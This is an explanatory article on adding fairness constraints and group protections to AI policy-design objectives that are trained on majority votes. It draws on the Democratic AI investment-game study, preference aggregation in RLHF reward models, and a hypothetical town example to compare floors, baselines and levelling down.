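# Combining majority preference with fairness constraints and group protections in AI-designed policy

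## Majority objectives and the proposal to constrain them

An AI-designed policy is a rule for a group of people, such as a tax schedule or a formula for sharing a common fund, that a computer has found. The computer searches many possible rules for one that scores well on a stated goal. Designers can choose any goal they can measure, and they have often chosen one such as total income or income adjusted for inequality. Some researchers have instead trained systems to produce whatever policy most people will vote for.

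A policy that makes 80 people in a town of 100 slightly richer and leaves the other 20 destitute can still win a majority vote, and an AI trained to maximize votes will tend to favor such policies. Constitutions address this problem by protecting some rights from majority vote. Hybrid objectives do something similar in AI training. They keep the vote as the goal but add a constraint, a penalty or a counting rule to protect fairness or a specific group.

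### Objectives and constraints

Economists call the general problem mechanism design. A designer looks for rules of exchange that lead to good outcomes when people respond to them in their own interest. Theorists can work out the best rules on paper only in simple cases; even an auction with two bidders and two items has only a partial solution. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews a newer approach, in which researchers train a neural network to search through far more rules than they could write down by hand.

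Training of this kind needs a single number, called the objective, to rank one rule above another. Programmers often write it as a cost function, which is the objective with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps, in whichever direction raises the objective. Anything outside the objective affects the result only through its effect on what the objective includes.

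A democratic objective is a training goal that rewards a policy for the votes or majority preference it wins. A constraint is a further condition on the policy, and it can be hard or soft. A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable policy must meet, whatever it costs in votes. Write V(p) for the votes that policy p wins and m(p) for the welfare it leaves to the protected group, meaning the group whose welfare or rights the added term guards. The problem then becomes:

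maximise V(p), subject to m(p) ≥ f

Here f is the floor, the lowest level of welfare a policy may leave to the protected group. A soft constraint puts a price on harm without forbidding it:

maximise V(p) − λ × h(p)

In this version, h(p) measures the harm to the group, and the multiplier λ sets how many votes offset one unit of harm. Because the constraint is soft, a policy that harms the group can still be chosen if it wins enough extra votes.

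### The investment game

The best-known democratic objective comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system solely to win votes for how it shared out money in a small online game.

Four people play a game for ten rounds. At the start of each round, every player receives some coins, called the endowment. One player, the head player, always receives 10 coins. The three tail players each receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group and stays fixed across rounds. Each player then privately decides how many coins to put into a public fund and keeps the rest. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, and a redistribution rule (the "mechanism") divides all of it among the players. Players are paid real money according to how well they do.

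Koster and colleagues compared their system with three rules that represent positions in political philosophy. Suppose the head player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while each tail player has 2 coins and puts in both. The fund holds 11 coins, which grow to 17.6, and the rules divide them as follows.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Head player's payout | Each tail player's payout |
|---|---|---|---|
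| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 times one's own contribution | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of one's endowment given | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All three rules had problems when 756 people played under them. With equal shares, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put into the fund, so they gain by holding back and relying on what others put in, and contributions fell from round to round. Under the libertarian rule contributions rose, but the head player had more to invest and got far ahead of the others when endowments were unequal. Under the liberal egalitarian rule the poorer tail players soon learned to contribute, while the head player's contributions stayed flat. The head player in the table's example starts the round with 10 coins and ends it with 7.5, which may explain why. A designer who wants votes has to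 please three tail players without discouraging the head player, who has the most to contribute.

### Training on votes

Koster and colleagues built simulated players because letting an untrained system experiment on thousands of groups of real people would have taken too much time and money. They collected roughly 4,000 sets of pilot data from people playing versions of the game, and trained neural networks to predict how many coins a player would put in next, based on the game so far.

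The virtual players also needed a way to vote. In the pilots the best predictor of a person's vote was relative payout, that is, the payout divided by that person's endowment. Each virtual player therefore preferred mechanism A to mechanism B with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the player's relative payouts under the two mechanisms, added up over ten rounds. When the totals are equal the vote is a coin toss. When the total under A is higher by 1, which means one extra endowment over the whole game, the player votes for A about 80% of the time. The formula has a side effect that matters for fairness. One extra coin raises R by 0.5 for a tail player with 2 coins and by only 0.1 for the head player, so a coin weighs five times as much in the poorer player's vote.

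The mechanism is another neural network. In each round it receives each of the four players' endowment, contribution and the ratio between the two, and it outputs four shares of the fund that add up to one. The researchers gave it no memory of earlier rounds and built it to treat players the same whichever seat they occupied. In each of 10,000 training updates, the computer simulated 512 games under the network and 512 under a rival rule, paired them, collected 2,048 simulated votes, and used the votes to adjust the network to win more of them. The rival rule was liberal egalitarian, which had won a simulated tournament among rules that blend the three positions in different proportions.

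The AI was trained to maximize the sum of the four players' votes, averaged over games. The objective contained no measure of inequality and no minimum for any player.

The last step was a series of contests with 2,508 new participants. In groups of four, they played ten practice rounds, then ten rounds under one "referee" and ten under another, without knowing which was the AI mechanism, and then voted for one of the two. A referee's share of the group's votes became the probability that the group would play a paid bonus game under that referee, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference. The team used data from earlier contests to update the virtual players and repeated the cycle to reach the final mechanism.

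### What the voters chose

The AI mechanism beat all three rules overall. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) also charted the votes by type of player. The two right-hand columns below show those counts summed across the games with unequal endowments.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI mechanism | Published share | Head players, unequal games | Tail players, unequal games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
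| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% | 68 of 153 (44%) | 329 of 459 (72%) |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% | 32 of 147 (22%) | 339 of 441 (77%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% | 192 of 343 (56%) | 519 of 1,029 (50%) |

The published figures contain two small errors, neither of which changes who won. Dividing 513 by 776 gives 66.1%. The charted counts for the libertarian contest add up to 716 ballots, not the 740 given in the text, and a total of 716 would put that share nearer 63%.

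The AI mechanism's narrowest win was over liberal egalitarian. In the two most unequal settings, where tail players had 2 or 4 coins, it took 47.4% of the vote and the difference was not reliable. Like liberal egalitarian, the AI mechanism paid people roughly according to the fraction of their endowment they gave, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. Voters seem to have liked a rule that punishes free riders. They also preferred the AI mechanism to human referees. The researchers trained 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but the AI mechanism still took 62.4% of the votes against them.

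The votes by player type are more informative about majorities than the totals. Against the libertarian rule, about three-quarters of the tail players backed the AI mechanism, compared with fewer than a quarter of the head players, who were the minority. Yet a majority of head players preferred the AI mechanism to the liberal egalitarian rule, so training on votes had not produced a mechanism that took as much as possible from the richest player. A likely reason is that head players could retaliate by keeping their coins, which shrinks the fund for everyone. A variant trained on simulated rational players, which paid mainly the tail players, lost to the original for that reason. The head players were protected because the others needed their coins, so the same objective would not protect a minority without such leverage.

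### "Tyranny of the majority"

Koster and colleagues warned that their own method, Democratic AI, may inherit from other democratic procedures a tendency to favour the many at the expense of the few, the "tyranny of the majority". They thought the danger less acute in their game because they had chosen endowments to resemble real income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. But they accepted that someone could use the method elsewhere in a way that favours a majority over a minority. As a possible remedy, they suggested adding to the cost function to protect minorities, as the law often does.

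In DeepMind's plain-language summary of the work, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) said more bluntly that they had ensured the minority consisted of the better-endowed players, and they called for more work on how to trade off the preferences of majorities and minorities. The vote shares show that three poorer players will back a rule that takes from one richer player. The study did not test the worrying case, in which a well-off majority decides how to treat a poor minority, and we can infer little about it from these votes.

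The supplementary text of the January 2022 preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, describes the remedy more specifically. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) wrote that one could, in theory, change the cost function to produce hybrid policies, with a democratic objective "mixed with hard or soft constraints that encouraged fairness or protected specific groups". They said they were "not advocating for or against such an approach" and only wished to point out that their pipeline did not rule it out. They also warned that the problem has no straightforward solution.

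The proposal is one sentence long and comes with no experiment. It doesn't specify a measure of fairness, a group to protect or a weight. It looks feasible to implement, since the simulator already calculates every virtual player's payout in every game, and a programmer could add a floor or a penalty to those payouts without changing the rest of the pipeline.

Adding a constraint gives up part of what made the method attractive. Koster and colleagues made votes the objective so that AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, would not have to decide what counts as a good outcome. With a constraint, somebody must decide which group gets a floor and how high to set it, and the votes the system is trained to win do not settle either question.

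Critics questioned the word "democratic". Saetra (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, called the concept essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning. That seems a fair description of the experiment, and it also matters for the remedy, because minorities in actual democracies rely on courts, parties and public argument as well as the ballot, while players in the game can only vote. The two sides disagree less about the role of AI in government than the label suggests. Koster and colleagues wanted people to choose the rival mechanisms, interpret the system's output and make the final decision about using it.

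### Later work by the same group

The group's follow-up system, *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), kept votes as its only goal but trained through elections against copies of itself instead of a hand-picked rival, over seven rounds of data collection with 1,656 people. It won 54.3% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian mechanism, a lead just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Balaguer and colleagues listed "dictatorship of the majority" among the method's limitations but built in no safeguard against it. They said real-world use might require researchers to restrict the set of policies in advance, so that nobody has to live under a harmful one during data collection. That would be a hard constraint, but its purpose is safe experimentation and it gives no particular group special protection.

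By 2025 the emphasis had moved from the cost function to the electorate. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original study, describe a problem of "group alignment": when the people affected by a policy disagree, which policy should the system adopt? Researchers must decide whom to sample and how to combine the answers. The 2022 study used crowdworkers and simple majority rule, which, they concede, risks disenfranchising people with legitimate minority views. They point to several improvements:

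- sampling stakeholders with more care
- better voting rules
- sortition, which means choosing representatives by lot, with machine learning to keep the selection unbiased
- tools that help people deliberate in ordinary language before anyone counts a vote

Every item on that list changes who votes, what they know when they vote, or how their votes combine, but none adds a condition that the winning policy must satisfy. A better sample would not have helped a group outnumbered in the population as well as in the sample, although a different voting rule might have.

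The review by Tacchetti and colleagues describes two mechanisms trained on votes, the 2022 original and HCMD-zero, and neither has a fairness constraint. It also covers the AI Economist, a simulated tax planner that has equality in its objective but holds no elections. Evidence on hybrid objectives therefore comes mostly from other settings, especially language models.

### Learning from human comparisons

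Most of the technical work on language models and hybrid objectives builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. The usual formula, P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), is the same S-shaped curve that Koster and colleagues used for votes. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Tacchetti and colleagues note that modelling preferences this way is now a standard part of preparing large language models. Majority rule enters when engineers pool the comparisons. A standard reward model gives each answer one score for everybody,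 so if 80 of 100 raters prefer answer a to answer b, the gap is about 1.39 in favour of a. The scores do not show who the other 20 raters were or how strongly they objected.

### The town example

A hypothetical town of 100 people illustrates the problem. Eighty are in the majority and 20 are in the minority, and the town must adopt one of four policies. Payments are per person, in arbitrary units.

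| Policy | Each majority resident | Each minority resident | Town total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 820 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 740 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 680 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 580 |

We assume that all residents vote for whichever policy pays them more. This is crude, but close to what happened in the investment game. When Koster and colleagues questioned players after the vote, the best predictor of a player's choice was which referee they expected to do better under, though their opinions about which referee was fairer also predicted votes.

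Every majority resident then ranks the policies A, B, C, D, and every minority resident ranks them in the opposite order. In a vote between A and B, the 80 majority residents prefer A (10 to 8) and the 20 minority residents prefer B (5 to 1), so A wins by 80 votes to 20. A beats C and D by the same count, because the majority's 10 for A exceeds its 7 for C and its 5 for D. In a single ballot on all four policies, A gets 80 votes, D gets 20, and B and C get none.

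The vote count doesn't measure how much each resident stands to gain or lose. Going from B to A gives each majority resident 2 more and takes 4 from each minority resident, and the result would still be 80 to 20 if A paid the minority nothing. Choosing the policy with the largest total payment would not help the minority either, because that is also A. Majority residents outnumber minority residents four to one, so their combined gains exceed the minority's losses. A system trained on votes alone would choose A. The 20 minority residents cannot hold back their coins as the head player did in the game, because the payments in this town stay the same whatever they do.

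## Checking whether majority preference harms a group

Policy A wins the town's vote by 80 to 20, but a group can lose a vote without suffering much harm. A constraint makes the majority give up some of what it wants, so before adding one, designers should find out how much the policy harms the smaller group and whether that group is harmed repeatedly.

### Measuring the loss

Designers can compare what a group would get under a policy with what it has now and with the most it could get under any policy on the list. They can also check whether the same group keeps losing across many decisions. Suppose the town currently runs policy C.

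| Policy | Majority, out of its best | Minority, out of its best | Majority, change from C | Minority, change from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1 of 9 | +3 | −5 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 5 of 9 | +1 | −1 |
| C | 7 of 10 | 6 of 9 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 of 10 | 9 of 9 | −2 | +3 |

Under A, the majority gets its best possible result, while the minority gets a ninth of its own best result and falls well below what it has today. B also leaves the minority worse off than now, but only by 1.

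Either comparison can mislead on its own. A group's best option may be unacceptable to everyone else, and compared with that option, every compromise looks like harm. C, for example, leaves both groups 3 short of their best. Comparing with the status quo can hide harm if the status quo is already unfair. If the town had run A for years, keeping A would take nothing away from the minority, even though it would still be getting only 1 out of a possible 9.

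Losses can even out over repeated votes. Suppose there are five votes on policies like these, and A wins each by 80 to 20. If the same 20 residents lose every time, each of them ends up with 5 and everyone else with 50. If a different 20 lose each time, every resident loses once and ends up with 41. In the second case, choosing B every time would have left each resident with only 37, so a rule protecting the losers of each vote would have made everybody poorer.

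Designers should count only the decisions on which the groups disagree, and they need a fair number of them. If a group with 20% of the population had a 20% chance of winning each dispute, it would lose ten out of ten about 11% of the time. The chance of losing every dispute drops below 5% only once there are 14 of them. The 20% win rate is only a benchmark, since people disagree about whether a minority should win in proportion to its size.

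### When the majority depends on the minority

Optimizing for majority preference sometimes limits the harm it does to a group. The clearest evidence comes from a mechanism that Koster and colleagues trained on simulated rational players to test whether their method needed human data.

Each of these players began with a random level of generosity. After every round, it shifted its contribution in the direction that would raise its own immediate return if the others did not change theirs. The rational players still voted by the formula the researchers had taken from human votes. When endowments were unequal, the resulting mechanism favoured the tail players, who cast three of the four votes.

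Then 736 people played under this mechanism and the original, human-trained one. Under the new one, the head player soon stopped contributing, the group's total earnings fell below those under the human-trained mechanism, and the tail players were worse off along with everyone else. The human-trained mechanism won 57.2% of the vote.

Neglecting the head player backfires, and even selfish tail players would do better to pay the head player to keep contributing. In a group where the head player has 10 coins and each of the three tail players has 4, the fund grows to 35.2 coins if everyone puts in everything. The tail players could give the head player 10 coins back, enough to break even, and keep 8.4 each. If the head player gets nothing and stops contributing, the fund grows to only 19.2 coins and each tail player gets 6.4.

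The votes fit this account only loosely. If leverage alone explained them, the human-trained mechanism should have won by the widest margin in the most unequal game, where the head player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins. Instead, it won about 65% of the vote in the mildly unequal games, where tail players had 6 or 8 coins each, but 51.4% when they had 4 and 55.4% when they had 2.

The experiment still suggests that it is useful to work out what the majority would lose if the smaller group stopped cooperating. The majority would lose a large part of the fund in the investment game but nothing in the town. Most minorities are probably more like the town's, since a poor group usually has less to withhold than a rich head player.

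### Averaging preferences

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines whether averaging everyone's preferences, instead of holding a vote, protects a minority. It starts from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers had proposed estimating each person's preferences as a list of weights, averaging the lists, and having the car follow the average.

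In the model of Feffer and colleagues, each option is a list of features, such as the number of pedestrians who die. A person's preference vector gives a weight to each feature, and the person prefers the option with the higher weighted total. Everyone in the majority has one vector and everyone in the minority, a share α of the population, has another. The system uses

average = α × (minority vector) + (1 − α) × (majority vector)

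Only the direction of the average matters, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of options unchanged. If options are equally likely to differ in any direction, two vectors disagree about a random pair of options with probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. Whenever the average departs from the majority's choice in a dispute, it must side with the minority, since there are only two options. It follows that

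minority's share of disputes = angle(average, majority) / angle(minority, majority)

For a minority of 20%, the formula gives these results.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs of options in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 19.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 15.6% |
| 120° | 67% | 11.6% |
| 150° | 83% | 6.0% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. This is because only the direction of the average vector affects the choice. A minority vector at right angles to the majority's changes that direction, but one pointing the opposite way only shortens the average. The town resembles the bottom row, since its two groups rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Averaging is still better for the minority than a vote on each dispute, in which a minority with uniform preferences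 would never win.

Feffer and colleagues next drop the assumption of honest reporting and let each group report any vector. A 20% minority can turn the average by at most 14.5° from whatever the majority reports. The majority can therefore exaggerate in the other direction just enough to make the average match its true preference. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each group makes a definite report and neither would gain by switching. If the average differed from the majority's true preference, the majority would switch, so in every such equilibrium the majority wins all the disputes. At 90°, a minority that won 15.6% of disputes under honest reporting now wins none.

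An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is below 165.5° with a 20% minority, or below about 138° with a 40% minority. At larger angles, the two groups can keep revising their reports forever, each undoing the other's last change.

The model assumes that each group is uniform and that people know enough about the average to manipulate it, which seems unlikely in a survey of millions. The shortfall under honest reporting occurs without such knowledge, so it is more worrying in practice. Feffer and colleagues also examined two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie but lets the majority win every dispute. Following one randomly chosen person gives the minority its proportional share on average, but the result depends heavily on chance, and other proportional voting methods are less erratic.

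### What a pooled reward model learns

Language models raise the same problem in a different form, because RLHF usually combines everyone's comparisons into one reward model. Suppose group g supplies a share w_g of the comparisons and prefers answer a to answer b with probability P_g(a over b). The pooled data contain only the weighted mixture:

P(a over b) = Σ w_g × P_g(a over b)

In the town, treating each policy as an answer, the mixture for A over B is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Training picks the scores r that make the recorded choices most likely. With only two answers and a gap d between their scores, the training loss is

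−P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log(1 − σ(d))

where σ is the S-shaped curve that turns a gap in scores into a probability. The slope of this loss is σ(d) − P, so the best gap satisfies σ(d) = P. The reward model reproduces the mixture exactly, and a larger group moves it in proportion to its share of the data.

With more than two answers, one set of scores generally cannot match every pair. If each pair turns up equally often, setting the slope to zero for each answer a gives

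Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a over b)

The right-hand side adds up how often a beats each of the other answers. Dividing this sum by the number of other answers gives a's Borda score. The left-hand side rises as r(a) rises, so a higher Borda score goes with a higher reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score.

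The town's Borda scores are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.2 for D. Solving the equations gives rewards of about 1.12, 0.35, −0.35 and −1.12. These rewards imply that only 10% of people prefer D, the minority's favourite, to A, although 20% do. Reinforcement learning can then widen the gap. If a language model begins by giving each of the four answers equally often, moderate training on these rewards makes it give A 56% of the time and D 6% of the time. Training five times as strong raises A to 98% and nearly eliminates D.

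Borda counting and majority rule agree in the town, but they can choose different policies. If the split were 60 to 40 and the minority ranked the policies B, C, D, A, majority rule would still choose A, which would beat every other policy by 60 to 40. A's Borda score would be 0.6. B would lose to A but beat C and D unanimously, so it would score 0.8, and a pooled reward model would put it first. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda counting favours broadly acceptable answers over answers with narrower majority support. Critics complain that this rewards blandness, but it can accidentally protect a minority.

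That protection is fragile. If the split returns to 80 and 20 with the same rankings, A wins again, by 0.8 to 0.73. But if we then add two policies that everyone ranks below B and the minority ranks above A, B's score rises to 0.84 and B wins, though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. For language models, the candidate answers depend on what the model happens to generate, and Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies of one answer can shift the rewards in this way.

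The way engineers collect and process labels also affects how preferences are aggregated. Some take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda counting with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. Even the Borda result can fail when the model is restricted. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that the standard method and broad generalisations of it violate basic principles of fair aggregation.

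None of these rules measures how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly pleases most users and badly hurts the students who need it. In the town example, if D gave each minority resident 90 instead of 9, it would be worth 2,200 to the town, compared with 820 for A, yet every comparison would have the same result as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, even unlimited comparisons are not enough to determine which option has the higher average benefit.

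### Finding the harmed group in real data

Comparisons alone are not enough to show whether majority preference harms a group. The simplest addition is to record who made each comparison and ask how much the outcome matters to them. Without group labels, engineers can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, then calculated what fraction of the variation in scores the answers explained. In one version, the figure was 0.89 for comparisons about helpfulness and 0.77 for comparisons about harmlessness, but it dropped to 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two sets without labels. A low figure suggests that people are judging by different standards, but it does not show who is harmed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that engineers cannot identify hidden types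 of rater from comparisons of two answers and need rankings of three or more.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the harm directly. They simulated 60 raters, who made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. One group of 20 preferred concise answers, another detailed answers and another technical ones. A single reward model trained on all the comparisons fit the three groups' preferences to very different degrees. The researchers then sorted the data into three clusters and trained a separate reward model on each.

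| | One pooled model | Three separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Group labelled "majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First group labelled "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second group labelled "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling lets majority preferences dominate, but their experiment cannot show this because the three groups had 20 raters each, so none was a majority. The pooled model also did worse than chance, which makes it a weak baseline. They call the setting noise-free, yet the simulated raters followed their own group's preference only 80% to 85% of the time. Holding back a quarter of the raters for testing leaves roughly 80 comparisons per group, so each group's accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The experiment does suggest that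 a single model works poorly for groups with conflicting preferences.

Separate models also don't help the town, which has to adopt one policy for everybody, whereas a chatbot can give short answers to some users and long answers to others. When one choice must serve everyone, the remedy has to change how that choice is made. MaxMin-RLHF does this by training for the group that fares worst.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for compromises that choosing a single winner might hide. Twenty Malaysian participants marked answers to locally relevant questions as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers and three raters. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more raters, so choosing one winner would discard another answer that most raters accepted.

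That figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The study does not establish that the discarded answers belonged to a particular group, but its question is useful to ask voters. If the town's residents would accept any policy that paid them at least 5, 80 people would approve of A, and all 100 would approve of each of B, C and D.

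## Stating who is protected and what they are owed

After designers find that a group is losing badly, they still have to define its protection precisely enough for a computer to apply it. They must decide who belongs to the group, how to measure how well its members are doing, and what the group can claim. In the town, different answers can lead to any of the four policies.

### Choosing the group

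A designer can protect a legal category (such as an ethnic minority), a cluster of people with similar preferences, or whoever ends up worst off.

| Group | Data the designer needs | People the definition can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Legal category | A record of each person's membership | People in hardship who belong to no listed category |
| Preference cluster | Many answers from each person | People who gave few answers, or who share the majority's tastes but have more at stake |
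| Worst off | A welfare measure that allows comparison between people, for every policy | People just above the bottom, and victims of discrimination who are not poor |

A legal category is the easiest to defend in public, because a legislature or court has already named it, and membership doesn't change with the policy. But it depends on records that developers often lack or avoid. *The invisible power of fairness* (Beretta, Santangelo and colleagues, 2019) lists sixteen definitions of fairness, including "fairness through unawareness", which keeps the sensitive attribute out of training. A system built that way can still harm an ethnic minority through data that correlate with ethnicity, such as income or neighbourhood. Without any record of ethnicity, developers also can't calculate the group's welfare m(p). A broad category can also hide a subgroup that does much worse than the average.

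Clusters require no sensitive records, but they identify disagreement, which alone is a weak reason for protection. The simulated raters who liked concise answers formed a cluster, yet few people would say that society owes them a guaranteed minimum. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study language models trained to please a target population while guaranteeing a minimum to a protected group. Their method needs both populations to label the same pairs of answers. They warn that the minimum protects a group only if the labels come from an identified group and somebody has justified the threshold. If one set of labels is about helpfulness and the other about safety, the same method balances two criteria without protecting any group.

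The worst off can be different people under different policies. In the town, the minority is worst off under A, B and C, but the majority is worst off under D, where it gets 5 and the minority gets 9. A rule that protects the worst off would therefore give majority residents some protection against D, which a rule that protects only the minority would not.

### Choosing the measure

Votes are easy to count but do not record the size of a loss. Income does, and it puts everyone on one scale. However, an extra unit of money usually matters more to a person who has one unit than to a person who has ten, and money leaves out things like safety or being able to use one's own language at school.

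Designers can also measure access to a service, such as the share of a group that gets a loan or a medical scan. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) defines a group's welfare as the fraction of its members who receive a positive decision. This measure is simple, but it counts a loan as a benefit even when the borrower cannot repay it.

Accuracy can be a useless measure for services that rely on prediction. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people. A program that tells everyone they are healthy is more than 99% accurate but finds no cancers. A better measure is recall, the proportion of eventual cancer cases that the program flags.

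Fairness measures for the same service can also conflict. Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, and 50 in one group and 20 in the other would repay. A bank that lends to exactly those 70 people treats every creditworthy applicant alike, but it lends to 50% of one group and 20% of the other. To lend to both groups at the same rate, it would have to approve people who will default or refuse people who would repay. Hu and Chen cite proofs that no classifier can in general satisfy every popular parity measure at once. They connect this with a question that the economist Amartya Sen raised in 1979, which collecting more data will not resolve: if fairness means equality of something, equality of what?

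### Why comparisons cannot set a floor

Predicted satisfaction is the natural measure for language models, because RLHF already produces a reward score for every answer. The trouble is that a floor needs an absolute level, and comparisons only contain information about differences. Under the usual formula, adding the same number b to the reward of every answer gives

σ((r(a) + b) − (r(a′) + b)) = σ(r(a) − r(a′))

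so no comparison changes, and no amount of comparison data can reveal the right value of b.

Suppose engineers ask minority residents to compare the town's policies, then fit scores to their somewhat noisy answers. The top row below shows those scores.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted scores | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Fitted scores plus 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Difference from C, on either scale | −3 | −1 | 0 | +2 |

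Both sets of scores predict that a minority resident will choose D over C about 88% of the time, and they fit the data equally well. But a floor of 4 rules out every policy on one scale and only A on the other.

Latham and Moharrami describe two solutions. One is to state the floor on a calibrated scale, where zero has a fixed meaning. Engineers might ask people whether each answer is acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did in Malaysia, and set zero at the point where half the group accepts. The unknown offset can differ from prompt to prompt, so a chatbot could require many extra questions.

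The alternative is to compare the new policy with a baseline:

group's average reward under the new policy − group's average reward under the baseline ≥ Δ

The offset appears in both terms, so it cancels. If the town currently runs C and sets Δ to zero, the minority must do no worse than now, and only C and D qualify. This rule is much easier to apply, but it offers a different guarantee and does little for a group that the status quo already treats unfairly.

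A baseline also does not explain the unit of measurement. A reward gap of 1 means people choose the better answer 73% of the time. A group whose members choose consistently will therefore show larger gaps than a group whose members choose less consistently, even if both care equally about the outcome.

Another limit of Latham and Moharrami's setup is that their minimum applies to the group's average reward over all prompts, so a model can meet it while serving the group badly on some of them. Similarly, if the town ran A for half the year and D for the other half, minority residents would average 5 but spend six months at 1.

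### Choosing the form of the claim

A minority can be owed a guaranteed minimum, equality with the majority, a share of the decisions, or a right it can enforce alone. The table shows how each applies to the town, with residents voting among the policies that qualify.

| What the minority can claim | Policies that qualify | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 each | B, C, D | B |
| No less than under the current policy, C | C, D | C |
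| The same payment as the majority | None (C comes closest) | C, if the town accepts the smallest gap |
| One decision in five | All | A four times, D once |
| A right to choose the policy | Whatever the minority picks | D |

In this example, minority residents do worse with a share of decisions than with a floor of 5. Over five rounds, the share gives each of them 1 four times and 9 once, for a total of 13, whereas the floor leads to B every time, for a total of 25. A share would be worth more if the minority cared much more about some decisions than others and could choose which one to win.

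The right in the last row is extreme. If the group had a narrower right, to refuse only policies that give it less than C does, the outcome would be C, as it is under the baseline. But designers enforce a floor inside the system whether or not the group wants it, while the holders of a right can waive it, for example by accepting B in return for a new school.

Beretta and colleagues argue that different definitions of fairness correspond to different ideas of democracy. Liberal democracy guarantees everyone certain basic rights, competitive democracy gives today's losers a fair chance to win next time, and egalitarian democracy reduces economic inequality. This mapping is an interpretation that they do not test, but it makes clear that the rows of the table reflect political commitments, so engineers cannot choose between them by checking which is easiest to program.

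### Equality by levelling down

Suppose someone proposes a fifth policy, E, that pays every resident 4. Only E satisfies strict equality, but all 100 residents would be better off under B, C or D. If the rule measures only the gap between groups, the town has to choose E.

Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that it is common in machine learning, where developers usually define fairness as a small gap between groups. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the system flags 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients. The designers reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk, which raises the 60 to 70 and also causes more false alarms. They judge that going further would cause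 too many, so they close the gap by reclassifying white patients as low risk until the system flags only 70 of the 100 who will develop cancer. This last step makes recall equal, but the system misses ten more cancers in white patients and finds no more in Black patients.

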